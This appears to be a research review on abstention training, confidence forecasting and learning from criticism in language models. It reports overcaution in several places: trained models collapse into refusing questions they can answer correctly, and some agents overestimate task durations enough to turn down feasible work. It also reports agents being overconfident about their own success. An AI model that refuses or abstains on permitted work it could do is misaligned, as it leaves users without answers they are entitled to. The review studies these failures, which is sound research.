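Changing the reward for abstaining should change how cautious a model is. If an abstention earns *a* instead of 0, and a wrong answer still earns −1, answering has the higher expected reward when 2*p* − 1 exceeds *a*, that is, when *p* exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. Jha and colleagues varied *a* for Granite and Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice medical questions, without the imitation stage.

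| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right | Granite: abstains | Qwen: right | Qwen: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41.0% |

Granite's swing from never abstaining to always abstaining is far too large to be noise, even with test sets of only about 100 questions. It needs an explanation, because a model that gets nearly half of a test right surely has some answers worth giving.

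### How training can silence a model

In August 2026, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, proposed a mechanism. Let *s* be the probability that the model answers a question. Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, v = ln(s/(1 − s)). An answer earns m = p − (1 − p)L on average and an abstention earns 0, so the expected reward is s × m. When *v* changes, the expected reward changes at the rate

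s(1 − s) × m.

Most training systems also have a KL anchor, a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If the model started at log-odds v₀ and the anchor has weight *β*, the anchor pulls *v* back at the rate

s(1 − s) × β(v₀ − v).

The effects of the reward and the anchor are both scaled by the factor s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1 percent of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01 percent of the time. Both effects therefore shrink toward zero as the model's answer rate approaches zero.

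Training would make the model abstain even on questions it can answer. Suppose it gets half the questions right with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.2, and an error loses 4.5 points. The threshold for answering is 0.82, so the model should answer the easy half and skip the rest. On average, an answer earns 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. If each question had its own value of *v*, training would raise it for the easy questions and lower it for the hard ones. But the model decides whether to answer with parameters that all questions share. The hard questions push those parameters toward abstaining much more strongly than the easy ones push them toward answering, so the model starts to abstain on both.

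It then rarely answers an easy question, so it rarely gets the reward it needs to learn to tell the two kinds apart. The anchor is too weak to correct this. Suppose the model began by answering 88 percent of questions and now answers 0.1 percent. With *β* at 0.001, a typical value, the anchor's pull is about 0.009 before it is multiplied by the shared factor and 0.000009 afterward.

The developer may not notice, because the average reward keeps improving. In this example it starts at about −1.3 and climbs towards 0, the reward for never answering. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time. A model can eventually recover, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how sharply it has to separate easy from hard questions.

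In their analysis, collapse requires that answering everything loses points on average, that questions share a limited internal signal, and that the model abstains during training. The first condition fits the medical questions well. Granite originally got 46.8 percent right, and it abstained on most questions only when the threshold was above that. Qwen got 67.5 percent right, above all four thresholds, and it never collapsed.

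### What GRPO does to the penalty

GRPO also distorts the penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If seven of eight rollouts abstain and the eighth gives a wrong answer that loses 4.5 points, the division cancels the 4.5 and the answer gets an advantage of −2.65. It would get the same advantage if the penalty were 1, and a right answer in its place would get +2.65. Once answers are rare, then, an error counts as much as a success, and the confidence threshold for answering moves from 0.82 back to 1/2. Training then encourages answers that are right only 60 or 70 percent of the time, which the high penalty was meant to prevent.

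Dynamic sampling doesn't help. It discards uninformative groups, here those in which every rollout abstained, and samples more. Each update is therefore stronger but takes more rollouts, so the expected effect per rollout stays the same.

### Tests of the collapse

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, including many it usually got wrong, and made its first token a choice between answering and refusing. On 500 held-out questions of a kind it could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. The model had kept the knowledge, since it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

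A control run removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three repetitions, which shows that failures on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the gradient from the reward was zero and the gradient from the anchor was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered about one question in 10,000 for some 6,000 steps and then recovered, with a median back at 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. A developer who stopped the run after a few thousand steps would have missed the recovery.

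The researchers built these training sets to meet their conditions, and they tested only Qwen models that had to commit to a refusal at the first token. They reconcile their account with TruthRL's success by noting that its penalty was 1 and that its retrieved documents may have made answering worthwhile on average. With documents, Llama did give more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG before training. Giving more wrong answers than right ones may make collapse possible, but it evidently doesn't guarantee it. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30.6 percent of questions right and 48.1 percent wrong, which seems to meet the condition, yet it still answered about a third of the questions after TruthRL.

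### Answer rates that ignore the reward

Even if a model doesn't collapse, it may settle on a cautious answer rate that the developer can't adjust. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) retrained TruthRL models with different rewards for abstaining, on three datasets of factual questions without retrieved documents. With a reward of −1, the same as for a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything. With −0.9, which implies a confidence threshold for answering of only 0.05, the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further to 0 made little difference.

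They also compared rewards for abstaining of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, across three models and three datasets. Coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38 to 46 percent as the reward increased, although it should have fallen.

The way GRPO normalizes rewards would explain part of this. If one rollout abstains and the other seven give wrong answers with a reward of −1, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. So on questions the model always fails, any reward above −1 reinforces abstention equally strongly. The exact reward matters only in groups that also contain a right answer.

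In the original TruthRL experiment, the same three rewards did produce different coverage on CRAG (85, 76 and 66 percent). Those runs used retrieved documents, which may have put right answers into more of the groups, though nobody has tested this explanation.

### Variants of the reward

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt the reward to each question's difficulty. For each group of rollouts, they calculate *p̂*, the share of attempted answers that are right, and add 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention. An abstention therefore gains 0.71 if one attempt in seven is right and loses 0.71 if six in seven are.

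The adjustment strengthens the signal but doesn't change the threshold, because it changes sign at 1/2, as the three-way reward already did. The gains were modest. TIAR scored higher than the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets when the precision and completeness of its abstentions were combined, and accuracy barely changed. This lead is weak evidence, because the results come from single training runs and a weaker version of the same adjustment made both measures collapse.

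*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) deals with questions that have no answer, such as a problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. On these questions, the model earns 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for saying what is missing. On answerable questions, it loses a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. The questions a model keeps getting wrong after criticism do have answers, so this reward would make it keep guessing. A developer who wants the model to abstain both on those questions and on unanswerable ones would have to combine two rewards that currently conflict over abstaining on answerable questions.

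### Taking abstention out of training

Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every question during training and report a confidence *q*, with the reward

αz + 1 − (q − z)²,

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer applies the threshold L/(1 + L) to the confidence only when the model is in use. The model cannot earn anything by going silent, so the factor that killed both gradients never arises.

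When *α* is 1, this reward equals RLCR's plus a constant, so it gives the same weak incentive to improve on questions the model almost always fails. When *α* is 2, the value they used, raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.0575 to the expected reward, compared with 0.0075 when *α* is 1. They prove that any *α* above 1 keeps some incentive to improve at every level of accuracy.

In their runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47 to about 80 percent, accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. If accuracy and the Brier score were measured on the same questions, the model could have scored about 0.21 by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence, so the improvement may come more from better answers than from better judgment of them. The researchers acknowledge that reading out the confidence was the bottleneck at this size.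 They obtained it with a small classifier on the model's activations and have not tested confidence stated in words.

### Answering better or abstaining better

If the threshold for abstaining is set after training, the model need not be trained to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked what abstention training adds over a selector, a separate component that withholds low-confidence answers. They compared the two at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered, because a model that answers fewer questions can usually get more of those answers right proportionally.

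At coverage *c*, the selective risk is exactly

r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *A* measures answering ability. It is the number of wrong answers the method corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. *D* measures distinguishing ability, and is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

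Suppose the original model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and two methods, a selector and a trained model, each answer 50. The selector doesn't change any answers, so *A* is 0. If 35 of the 50 answers it withholds were wrong, *D* is 0.70 and the risk is 0.80 − 0.70, or 10 percent. The trained model withholds 34 wrong answers, so its *D* is 0.68, but it fixes three of the remaining errors, which makes *A* 0.06 and the risk 6 percent. The trained model therefore makes fewer mistakes than the selector, even though it is slightly worse at choosing which answers to withhold.

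TruthRL was about as good at choosing when to abstain as a good selector. Averaged over three models and three datasets, 84.3 percent of the questions it declined to answer were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 59.5 percent for a selector based on the probability of the answer's tokens, 74.8 percent for one based on P(True), and 84.6 percent for one based on semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers and checks whether they agree. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from *A*, its improvement in answering, which averaged 5.1 points.

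The split depends on the original model's answers. If a model retrained with TruthRL abstains on a question that the original model answered correctly but that it would now get wrong, the formula counts this as a poor abstention. This doesn't affect the total risk, but *D* may understate how well a retrained model judges its own current answers.

### Train for accuracy, then select

The obvious alternative to TruthRL is to train a model only to answer well and add a selector afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They trained the same three models with a right-or-wrong reward, then fitted a probe to each model's activations to predict whether an answer was right. The table gives the average selective risk at the coverage of each abstention-trained model. UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method, uses the model's current results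 to recalculate the advantage of abstaining.

| Coverage set by | Abstention training | Original model with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 for abstaining | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

On these tests, R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the untrained model with a selector. TruthRL was a stronger baseline. Across TruthRL's three abstention rewards, TAPS had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average.

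That average combines different results across models. On Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, TAPS had 5.1 points less risk than TruthRL. On the other two models it had 0.3 points more. The evidence suggests that the two methods perform about equally on ordinary models and that TAPS does better on the one reasoning model in the study, but one model is hardly enough to establish a rule about reasoning models.

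Accuracy training improved the answers everywhere, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but often weakened the model's own signals of confidence, especially in Llama. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. A selector, like R-Tuning's labels, is therefore specific to one version of the model, but refitting a small classifier takes much less compute than retraining the model.

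A major practical advantage of TAPS is that a hospital and a quiz app can use the same model with different thresholds. A developer can also add a selector to TruthRL, but the selector can only make the model more cautious, because there is no answer to release when the model abstains. This combination sometimes did better than TAPS at low coverage on two of three datasets.

To match TruthRL's coverage, the researchers ranked all the test answers by confidence and kept the same number of top answers as TruthRL had given. A deployed system has to judge each answer as it arrives, using a threshold chosen in advance. The comparison doesn't show whether such a threshold would work as intended.

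### A threshold set in advance

Terven and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B. They gave 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining when *p*, the probability of being right, exceeds τ. This is equivalent to the earlier rule with a penalty of τ/(1 − τ). They used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which correspond to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7.

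Their learned selector is a fine-tuned copy of the answering model that judges whether a proposed answer to a question is true. They trained it on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions and calibrated its probabilities on another 500 questions. The baseline was the original model's P(True), calibrated on the same 500. They also trained the answering model to abstain, using four variants of reinforcement learning. The table averages results over both thresholds and, for the trained systems, over three training runs.

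| | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| TriviaQA, best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| TriviaQA, learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| NQ-Open, calibrated P(True) | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open, best reinforcement-learning variant | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| NQ-Open, learned selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
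| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered about 50 percent more questions than the P(True) baseline, made fewer errors, and scored higher in all three runs. Nearly all the extra coverage came at the stricter threshold, where P(True) released two of 2,000 answers and the selector released 20.9 percent. At the looser threshold, both released about 40 percent, but the selector's risk was 16.2 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for P(True).

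NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, was new to the selector. To do better than never answering, a system needs a selective risk below 35 percent at the looser threshold and below 15 percent at the stricter one. The selector's risks were 45.7 and 33.8 percent, so it did worse than never answering, though it beat the baseline on average. Strict grading exaggerates the failure somewhat, because the program marked some correct answers wrong for their wording. After the researchers corrected the cases they had reviewed, the average score was −0.004, which they could not distinguish from zero.

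The reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive because, in each of the three planned comparisons between variants, the better variant changed from one run to another. The researchers cite a known difficulty, which is that if all eight rollouts answer, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes the change. The comparison with the selector is also uneven, since the reinforcement-learning runs used 504 questions and the selector used 2,000. But the selector gave the clearer result in less time, with its three runs taking 1.9 hours and the twelve reinforcement-learning runs taking 23.7.

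### What remains in dispute

Supporters of abstention training can still claim that TruthRL matches the best selectors on two of three models without needing a selector when the model is in use. Semantic entropy requires ten extra answers per question, and a probe requires access to the model's activations. TruthRL also improved the model's answers while training it to abstain, and did not reduce accuracy on GSM8K, which was not in the training data. Supporters might add that the collapse has appeared mostly in small models or in training sets designed to produce it.

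Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that abstention training should have to beat an accuracy-trained model with a good selector at the same coverage, and so far it has done so only in some settings. Che and colleagues go further and would keep abstention out of training whenever answering everything loses points on average. Persistent errors create this condition, so a trainer who uses many of them with a reward for abstaining is taking the risk that Che and colleagues describe.

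No system in these experiments received criticism. A selector could take the objection as input along with the answer, and its threshold could then depend on how reliable the critic is and how serious an error would be. The NQ-Open results suggest the selector would also need calibration on the kinds of questions and critics it will be used on.

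## The view that the model should learn its limits

The fourth view is that a model should learn from its persistent errors which kinds of task it tends to fail, so that it can predict failure before it starts. This knowledge applies to new questions of the same kind, whereas lower confidence in 7,016,652 applies only to an answer the model has already written. Given two new four-digit numbers to multiply, the model would expect to get the product wrong and would use a calculator, pass the problem to a stronger model or ask for help.

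Learning its limits is most useful to a model when attempts take a long time. A wrong answer to a multiplication problem wastes a few seconds, but a coding agent can work for hours on a task it will never finish. A persistent error is also more informative than an ordinary one, because it shows that the model failed even with help. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma4-31B but fell behind with feedback, so a user who can supply criticism would choose the wrong model if they relied on a forecast of first attempts.

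### Forecasts before the first attempt

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. They called the prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". Unlike P(True), it depends only on the question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training set contained that question 20 times labeled "know" and 10 times labeled "don't know", so the best prediction was two thirds.

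The forecasts worked well on new trivia questions but only partly on other tasks. After training on trivia alone, a 52-billion-parameter model could tell very well which arithmetic problems were harder for it, with a discrimination of 0.93, but not how many it could solve. Its Brier score on those problems was 0.19, compared with 0.04 after training on arithmetic and other tasks as well. On a story-completion test, its forecasts were uniformly low and its Brier score was 0.43, worse than always forecasting 50 percent.

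Much of P(IK) also apparently reflected how hard a question was in general, rather than what the particular model knew. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data on questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's average P(IK) was only 5 to 7 points higher on the questions it alone could answer than on those only the other could.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examines predictions of whether a coding agent will succeed at a whole task. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code. It could read files but not run anything. The table covers 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software.

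| | Actual success | Forecast after the work | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the forecasts, although the differences before and after seeing it were within the noise. Forecasts made during the work were no better for deciding when to stop. Claude's average forecast fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on tasks that Claude went on to solve.

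Models can also be too pessimistic about how long they will take to finish a task. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three newer agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated the time for 83 percent of tasks, GPT-6 Astra for 66 percent and Fable 5.1 for 63 percent. An agent that turned down tasks it expected to take too long would turn down some that it could finish in time.

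### What failures in a conversation teach

A model can learn about its limits within one conversation, without any training. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine contracts to solve Python problems. A model earned a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure and got nothing for declining. It could see the results of its earlier contracts. The problems were chosen so that the model could solve half of them, which makes the expected profit per contract

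½ × (share of solvable problems accepted − share of unsolvable problems accepted).

Accepting everything, or half at random, earns nothing on average. Accepting 70 percent of the solvable problems and 30 percent of the others earns 20 cents per contract.

Failure led some models to accept fewer contracts, but they did not get much better at choosing which ones to accept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted nearly every contract at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. It had some ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart from the start, and that ability did not improve, but failure made it cautious enough to use it. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about nothing. Every model tested still forecast a success rate above 50 percent at the end.

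The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their own forecasts, so better forecasts should have improved their profits. In other settings, a model may recognize an obstacle and carry on regardless. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested agents on command-line tasks, some of which couldn't be completed as given. The agents recognized the obstacle in 84.4 percent of cases, but only 40.6 percent met a stricter standard that also required acting accordingly and responding properly when challenged. These obstacles were in the tasks, not in the agents' abilities, but an agent could also fail to act on a limit of its own.

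### Training the forecast

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it. They sampled five answers to each problem. In mathematics, they labeled a problem solvable if any of the five was right. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the model's choice matched the label and −1 when it didn't.

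They scored the choices from 0 to 1, with equal weight on recognizing solvable and unsolvable problems. Training raised the score in mathematics from 0.53 to 0.80 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.51 to 0.80 for Qwen3-4B, and the models remained about as good at solving problems. By contrast, across six models, the version that imitated only the labels kept about a third of its original performance in mathematics and a fifth in science.

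The trained choices were useful. Qwen3-1.7B solved 60 percent of the mathematics problems alone, and a much larger model solved 86 percent. When the small model chose which problems to pass to the larger one, the pair solved 73 percent, compared with 65 percent when the same number of problems were chosen at random. But the labels are lenient, since a problem that the model solves one time in five will usually count as solvable.

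These forecasts were also more specific to the model than P(IK) had been. Yang and colleagues tested this on programming problems, which were not in the training data. After they controlled for another model's success rates, the models' choices still correlated with their own success rates (0.22 to 0.32). When they controlled for the models' own success rates instead, the correlations with the other model's success rates were only 0.04 to 0.09.

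Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to forecast its success on longer tasks, and groups of failed attempts are useful for this. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a Qwen2.5-7B agent state its chance of eventual success at every step of simulated household tasks. Each step earned a Brier reward based on the attempt's final result. As in RLCR, this reward favors low confidence even when every attempt at a task fails. Because the reward also applies to the first step, the agent learns to expect failure on that kind of task before it has seen the result of any action.

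Discrimination at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the reward. At that step, the agent still couldn't tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed, so it had learned to judge tasks but not individual attempts. The improvement made little practical difference when Hathidara kept only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps. The trained agents succeeded on 35 to 36 percent of those tasks and the untrained agent on 36 percent. Training mainly let the agent make a judgment at the first step that the original agent could already make after a few steps.

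### Quitting partway through

A model need not decide everything before it starts. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat abstention as an action that the model can take at any token of its reasoning. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and quitting earns a fixed amount *c*, which represents the value of a fallback such as asking a person. Let *V* be the chance that the model will end up with the right answer, given the question and everything written so far. If the model quits with probability *u*, its expected reward is

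u × c + (1 − u) × V.

This is highest at *u* = 1 when *V* is below *c* and at *u* = 0 when *V* is above *c*, so the rule is to quit as soon as *V* falls below *c*. If *c* is 0.4, a model continues while its chance of success is 0.6 and quits when a bad step lowers that chance to 0.3.

The rule can make a model quit too early, because *V* leaves out the option to quit later. Suppose *V* is 0.35 and the next step is equally likely to reveal a promising approach, with a 70 percent chance of success, or a dead end. Under the rule, the model quits at once and earns 0.4. A model that waited one step would continue in the first case, for 0.7, and quit in the second, for 0.4, which averages 0.55. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule never does worse than deciding before the start, but they prove that it is the best possible rule only when the underlying model already answers as well as any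 model could.

They trained a small network on the model's internal activations to estimate *V*. They labeled every position in a finished solution 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when the models answered only 10 percent of the problems.

| Decision to quit | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
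| Never (all problems answered) | 16% | 43% |
| Before starting, best method | 34% | 69% |
| After 100 tokens, best method | 33% | 75% |
| At any token | 64% | 91% |

Phi-3-mini's high accuracy at this setting comes with fewer right answers, about 6 per 100 problems compared with 16 when it answers everything. But at the same coverage, watching the reasoning gives nearly twice the accuracy of a forecast from the question alone, so that forecast misses a lot. Quitting partway at this setting also saved 92 to 95 percent as much computation as deciding before the start would have.

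Davidov and colleagues trained their estimates on thousands of known outcomes, whereas Kaddour and colleagues simply asked Claude, which probably explains why Claude's doubts during coding tasks were uninformative by comparison. A similar network could estimate whether another attempt is worthwhile after a criticism, but these experiments covered only single attempts without a critic.

### Which kind of task did the model fail?

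To learn a limit from a failure, the model has to know how far the failure generalizes. Suppose it gets 3A7F2 × 1C94B wrong in base 16, where the digits run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F, and stays wrong after criticism. It may have trouble with this problem, with base-16 arithmetic, with long calculations, or only with long calculations in base 16. Three further tests would distinguish these possibilities:

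| Source of the trouble | Other five-digit products in base 16 | One-digit products in base 16 | Five-digit products in decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| This problem | Right | Right | Right |
| Base-16 arithmetic | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Long calculations | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Long calculations in base 16 | Wrong | Right | Right |

The Claude models that Jiang and colleagues tested had little trouble with five-digit products in decimal but failed most of them in base 16, so the failures don't come from a general inability to do multiplications of this length. The tasks didn't include short base-16 products, so the results don't show whether the models would fail at those too.

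Real results will be less clear-cut than the table. Multiplying two five-digit numbers requires 25 one-digit products. If the model gets each of those right 95 percent of the time in base 16, it will get all 25 right only 28 percent of the time, even before any mistakes in the additions. Multiplying two-digit numbers requires only four, which it will get right 81 percent of the time. A slight weakness in base 16 can therefore look like an inability to do long calculations, so a forecast that varies with both base and length would be more accurate than a list of forbidden tasks. Each test also needs a fair number of problems, because ten failures out of ten are still compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a success rate as high as 26 percent.

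The choice of category matters because the model can make it too broad or too narrow. If it learns that it can't do long calculations, it will hand over decimal products it could have done, and if it learns only that it can't do this one product, it will fail on the next.

*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such categories. A language model proposes ways to divide a set of test questions without access to the tested model's results. A program then picks the division with the most consistent results within each group. For right-or-wrong results, the program measures inconsistency by the variance a(1 − a), where *a* is a group's accuracy.

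Suppose a model gets the following numbers of products right out of ten:

| | Decimal | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 8 |
| Long | 9 | 1 |

Overall accuracy is 70 percent and the variance is 0.21. Splitting the problems by base lowers the average variance to 0.148, and splitting them by length lowers it only to 0.17, so the program splits by base first. It then splits the base-16 problems by length, which lowers their variance from 0.248 to 0.125. This produces a category of long base-16 products, with an accuracy of 10 percent.

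The method needs successes as well as failures. In a collection of only persistent errors, accuracy is zero in every group, so no way of dividing the questions is better than any other. The categories that Chen and colleagues found held up on new questions. They tested five models on four benchmarks, and in all 20 combinations the rankings of weak categories on the two halves of the questions correlated at 0.70 or more.

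A trained forecast may also rely on a problem's broad category. Yang and colleagues shuffled their models' choices among problems from the same benchmark, and the scores fell by only 3 to 10 points. Much of the models' skill therefore came from recognizing that a problem resembled school arithmetic or a competition question, rather than from judging the particular problem.

### When a limit changes

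A model's limits depend on its tools, its information and how much effort it spends. A model that can't multiply in base 16 on its own can still write a line of Python that does. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) therefore separates the parts of a task that a model can do alone from those that require a tool. One of Kadavath and colleagues' models estimated its chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 at 18 percent, and at 78 percent when the relevant encyclopedia article came before the question. A trained forecast can change with the model's circumstances in this way, unlike a fixed statement that the model doesn't know about rodeos.

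A limit also doesn't necessarily carry over to another model. When Yang and colleagues used a policy trained for Qwen3-8B to decide which problems Qwen3-1.7B should attempt, the smaller model attempted too many, and the gap between the share attempted and its accuracy was 11 points. With the smaller model's own policy, the gap was 0.3 points. New versions of a model can also get worse as well as better. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was 41.2 points less accurate than GPT-5.2 on calculations with large numbers in a reading test, although their overall scores differed by only 0.7 points. The size of the drop is uncertain because it is consistent with a difference of seven questions out of 17.

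Training can remove a limit. In one case, seven of ten copies of a small model learned to solve problems that the original had failed in all eight attempts. Forecasting a limit can also help remove it. Yang and colleagues used a trained model's choices to select medical questions that were probably beyond it but not hopelessly hard. Training Qwen3-4B on 5 percent of the available questions, chosen this way, raised its accuracy from 42 to 57 percent, compared with 48 percent after training on all of them. After that training, the forecasts used to pick the questions would have needed updating.

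A model that always acts on an outdated limit gets no evidence that the limit is outdated. If it sends every base-16 multiplication to a calculator, it never produces the correct answers that would show it has improved. Developers can avoid this by having the model also attempt a small random sample of the tasks it delegates. If its success rate has risen from near zero to 30 percent, the chance that 20 such attempts all fail is less than 0.1 percent.

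## The view that the correction itself should be learned

The fifth view is that the model should learn the correction itself, so that it writes 96,252 at the first addition with no critic present. A model that lowers its confidence, abstains or predicts its own failure still can't multiply 1,234 by 5,678.

The main argument for this view is that criticism contains information that a right-or-wrong reward lacks. The reward provides at most one bit of information about an attempt, and when every attempt in a group is wrong, it gives the model nothing to learn from. The critic's reply also identifies where the error is, in the first addition. An error message can identify the line where a program failed and the input that caused the failure.

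In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such text helps a model on questions it keeps failing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning until it stopped improving, and it still failed about 29 percent of its training questions in all four attempts. They then showed it one of three messages and asked it to revise those answers.

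| Message | Failed questions repaired |
|---|---|
| The solution is incorrect | 7.1% |
| The solution is incorrect, and the correct answer is given | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4% |

The first row shows roughly how much a second try helped by itself, so most of the repairs in the last row came from the content of the critique. This is more impressive because only 60 percent of the critiques counted as valid. In the second row, giving the answer without any working helped no more than the verdict alone on these mathematics problems. That is surprising, since Tran's models usually adopted a correct answer that the user supplied.

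### Rescoring the failed attempt

One way to learn from the criticism is to have the model reread its own failed attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Distillation trains one model to match another's probabilities, and in self-distillation both are the same model with different prompts.

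The model first attempts the question as usual, and the environment returns feedback, such as an error message. The same model then gets the question together with the feedback. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old attempt and calculates, at each position, how probable every possible next token is now that the feedback is in the prompt. In this role the model is the self-teacher. Finally, the trainer updates the model so that its probabilities without the feedback move towards the self-teacher's. The advantage of a token is

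A = log p(token with feedback) − log p(token without feedback).

Suppose that at the first addition in the multiplication, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the wrong sum, 106,252, and 0.08 to the right one, 96,252. (For simplicity, each sum counts as one token.) With the criticism in the prompt, these probabilities become 0.20 and 0.75. The advantage is then ln(0.20/0.90) = −1.50 for the wrong sum and ln(0.75/0.08) = +2.24 for the right one. If the criticism doesn't change the probabilities of the four correct partial products, their advantage is 0.

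GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage and scores only the tokens the model wrote. SDPO compares probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it can favor 96,252 directly even if the model never wrote it.

In a real example, Qwen3-8B wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*. The feedback was "Don't include n," with no corrected code. When the model rescored its code, its probabilities changed mainly where the code set the end of the range.

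Rescoring adds little computing time because the model generates no new text, but it needs a self-teacher that changes slowly or not at all. With such a self-teacher, accuracy reached 49 to 51 percent. When the self-teacher changed as fast as the model being trained, accuracy peaked at 36 percent and training eventually broke down.

### How well it worked on programming problems

Those figures come from LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on error messages and failed tests. If another attempt in the same group had passed, the self-teacher was also given that program. The model's score rose from 27.9 percent to 48.8 percent with SDPO, and to 41.2 percent with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. The tests used in training were a random half of those used for the final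 score, so the comparison mostly measures how well each method learned these problems rather than how well it would do on new ones.

They then varied what the self-teacher could see. The table shows the self-teacher's accuracy when it wrote answers itself before training, and the model's accuracy without feedback after 60 training steps.

| Shown to the self-teacher | Self-teacher before training | Model after training |
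|---|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the model | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

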